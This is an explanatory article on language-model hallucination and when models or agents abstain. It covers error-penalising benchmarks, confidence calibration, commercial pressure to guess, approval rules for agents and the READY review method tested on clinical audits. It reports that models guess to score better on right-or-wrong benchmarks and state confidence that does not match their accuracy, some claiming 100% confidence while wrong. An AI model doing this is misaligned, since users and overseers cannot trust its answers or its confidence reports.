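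Some newer models do decline to answer. On a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 4% for two Gemini 4 models. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. A low hallucination rate means little on its own, because a model can achieve it by declining almost every question.

### How well a model's confidence predicts its errors

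A model can follow a stated confidence cutoff only if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training but less so after later training. Without the agreement check, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. They would have scored higher by declining every question, which is strong evidence that they were overconfident.

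On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it. They warn against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user who ignores the reported confidence will still believe the answers. They prefer to test the model's behaviour by raising the stated confidence cutoff for answering and checking whether its answers become more accurate as it declines more questions.

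*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on auditing patient records and rating their confidence in each verdict. The ratings separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an area under the curve, the measure used for sepsis scores, of only 0.56 to 0.71. Some Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. More accurate systems did not produce ratings that separated right from wrong verdicts any better.

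Developers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that declines to answer when the repeated answers disagree too much. On school-level mathematics problems, it declined 18.8% of questions. On a harder set, 82.5% of the answers it gave were right, but it declined half of the difficult questions. The method cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently, because the repeated answers still agree.

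Another option is to have a separate program compare an answer with published evidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, did this for scientific claims with six language models. Declining the least certain cases reduced errors substantially, while accuracy differed only modestly between models. The researchers assumed that endorsing a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, and that declining does no harm. On those assumptions, a system should answer only when it is certain, so they still had to choose how many questions it should answer.

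### Whether leading benchmarks have changed

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, scores real conversations from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing falsehoods (5 or 6).

The clearest change since then is in which tests count. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis removed three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding from version 4.0 of its overall index, partly because models had nearly mastered them, and added its own test that penalizes errors. Anthropic has also reported a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues call this score arguably better than plain accuracy, but doubt that a 50% cutoff suits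 every use.

These steps give developers some reason to reduce guessing. But they mostly add new tests instead of rescoring old ones, so a developer can still improve its results on many familiar benchmarks by making its model guess.

### The commercial case against "I don't know"

A company that sells a chatbot has good reasons to limit how often it declines. In the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions, which would disappoint users, and a competitor's model that always answers might seem more capable. Caution can also cost money. For the agreement check in the *Nature* experiment, the company has to run the model three times for each question, twice to answer it and once to compare the answers.

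Guesses can also be useful. A programmer can run a suggested fix in seconds and discard it if it fails, and someone trying to remember a film title loses little by checking a wrong one. For these users, a cutoff of 20% might be reasonable.

Guessing does not always produce many more useful answers. In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini gave only two more right answers per 100 questions than the other model, and 49 more wrong ones. A user who knew this would prefer o4-mini only if one extra right answer outweighed about 25 extra wrong ones. But users who cannot recognise the errors see only that o4-mini answered 99 questions and the other model 48. The commercial pressure to guess is therefore probably greatest where users are least able to check the answers.

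Users also differ in how much an error harms them. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how many people a lift can carry. They acknowledge that users rarely state a cutoff. The 2025 paper calls it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but assign no numbers.

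In practice, the developer's default applies to most conversations. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a developer can set this default directly during training. The researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know", and the size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

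A business that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own confidence cutoff to the model's standing instructions. A law firm might require 95% confidence before the model answers, and a quiz app might require none. This puts the choice closer to the people who know how serious an error would be, but it works only if the model's confidence estimates are accurate enough for it to follow the instruction.

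### When an agent should ask first

An agent that asks for approval abstains from acting until a person decides. Under Chow's rule, the worse a mistake would be relative to an interruption, the more confident the agent must be to act without asking. If wrongly renaming a file is 5 times as bad as an interruption, the agent must be at least 80% confident that the action is right. The cutoff is 99.5% if sending a client the wrong email is 200 times as bad as an interruption, and 99.99% if deleting the only copy of a database is 10,000 times as bad.

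A system that reports 100% confidence in most cases cannot reliably distinguish 99% from 99.99%. This is a good reason to require approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, however confident the agent is. Developers can build such rules with existing tools. Chatrath and colleagues describe how Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, can require approval for selected actions and let a person interrupt or redirect an agent.

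A rule that requires approval for certain types of action is easy to understand, but it ignores context. Deleting a temporary file is harmless, while editing one line of a payroll file may not be. If the developer responds by requiring approval for more types of action, users will get more requests and may start approving them unread, much as clinicians dismiss alerts when there are too many. Asking less often can therefore stop more harmful actions, even if the developer wrongly exempts a few, as long as users read enough of the remaining requests.

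The share of requests that users approve does not show how carefully they read them. A user who approves 98 of 100 requests may have read them all and rejected two harmful ones, or may have read only two and rejected both. A developer could check whether users are reading by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any attentive reader would refuse.

An outsider judging an approval rule needs to know what share of harmful actions the agent takes without asking and what share of harmless actions it interrupts the user for. A single accuracy figure can mislead. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a rule that never asks for approval is right 99.9% of the time.

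### READY and the cheapest sufficient review

An agent can finish its work and then pass doubtful results to a reviewer, instead of asking for approval before it acts. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, propose a method called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY) for deciding how much review is enough.

An organization first chooses a reliability target, which is the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together must get right. The agent then works through a set of test cases and states its confidence in each result. The organization accepts results above a cutoff and sends the rest to a person. If c is the share it accepts, a the accuracy of the accepted results and h the accuracy of the reviewers, overall reliability is

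R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one that meets the target with the fewest reviews. The organization finds the cutoff for this policy on half of the cases, then tests it unchanged on the other half. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on R reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 750 clinical audits. The question in one audit was whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They set the target at 76% and assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time.

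| System | Accuracy alone | Share of cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

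Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence values are a less reliable guide to its errors. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and using any of them as the cutoff would either miss the target or require full review.

The researchers point out that comparing systems at a single reliability target can mislead. They aimed five points above the target when choosing cutoffs, to allow for luck, and systems that used few distinct confidence values often overshot the target by more than that. Qwen 3.7 Plus was better than MiniMax M3 at ranking its own verdicts but needed 61.9% of them reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable cutoff gave far more reliability than necessary.

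The assumption about reviewers matters more. Nobody measured how accurate reviewers would be on the cases the agents passed to them, which may be harder than average. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, three of the 15 qualifying systems would no longer qualify. Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, so a hospital could check whether its own reviewers are that accurate before relying on the result.

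READY is also easier to apply to finished work than to approval requests, because the researchers could try many cutoffs on the same saved audits. But when a person rejects an action halfway through a task, the agent does something different next, so an organization would have to rerun or simulate the task for each approval rule. The researchers left large tests of this kind to future work.

### Who sets the reliability target

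READY finds the cheapest way to meet a target, but the organization that uses the agent has to supply the target. The choice of target can matter more than the choice of agent. With a target of 76%, most of the systems could handle more than half of the audits without review. At 85%, all of them needed review in more than 90% of cases. Above 90%, none could meet the target, because the reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time.

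A target also implies a judgment about how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one error. With Sonnet 5, reviewing 29.6% of cases leaves about 14 errors per 100 audits, 11 of them in results that nobody checks. Reviewing the other 70 cases would prevent roughly four more errors, or one for every 16 reviews. A hospital that stops at 29.6% is acting as if preventing an error is not worth 16 reviews. The hospital pays for the reviews, but patients may bear much of the harm from errors, so the hospital has a financial reason to choose a low target.

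A standard of "no worse than a human" would instead require 90% reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time, which would leave these agents almost nothing to do alone. If the hospital audits few records because it lacks staff, a lower target is easier to defend, since the realistic alternative to an imperfect audit is no audit.

The basic target also counts every error equally, although overlooking a kidney injury may do more harm than reporting one that did not occur. READY includes an optional, separate limit on severe errors, but the organization again chooses the number.
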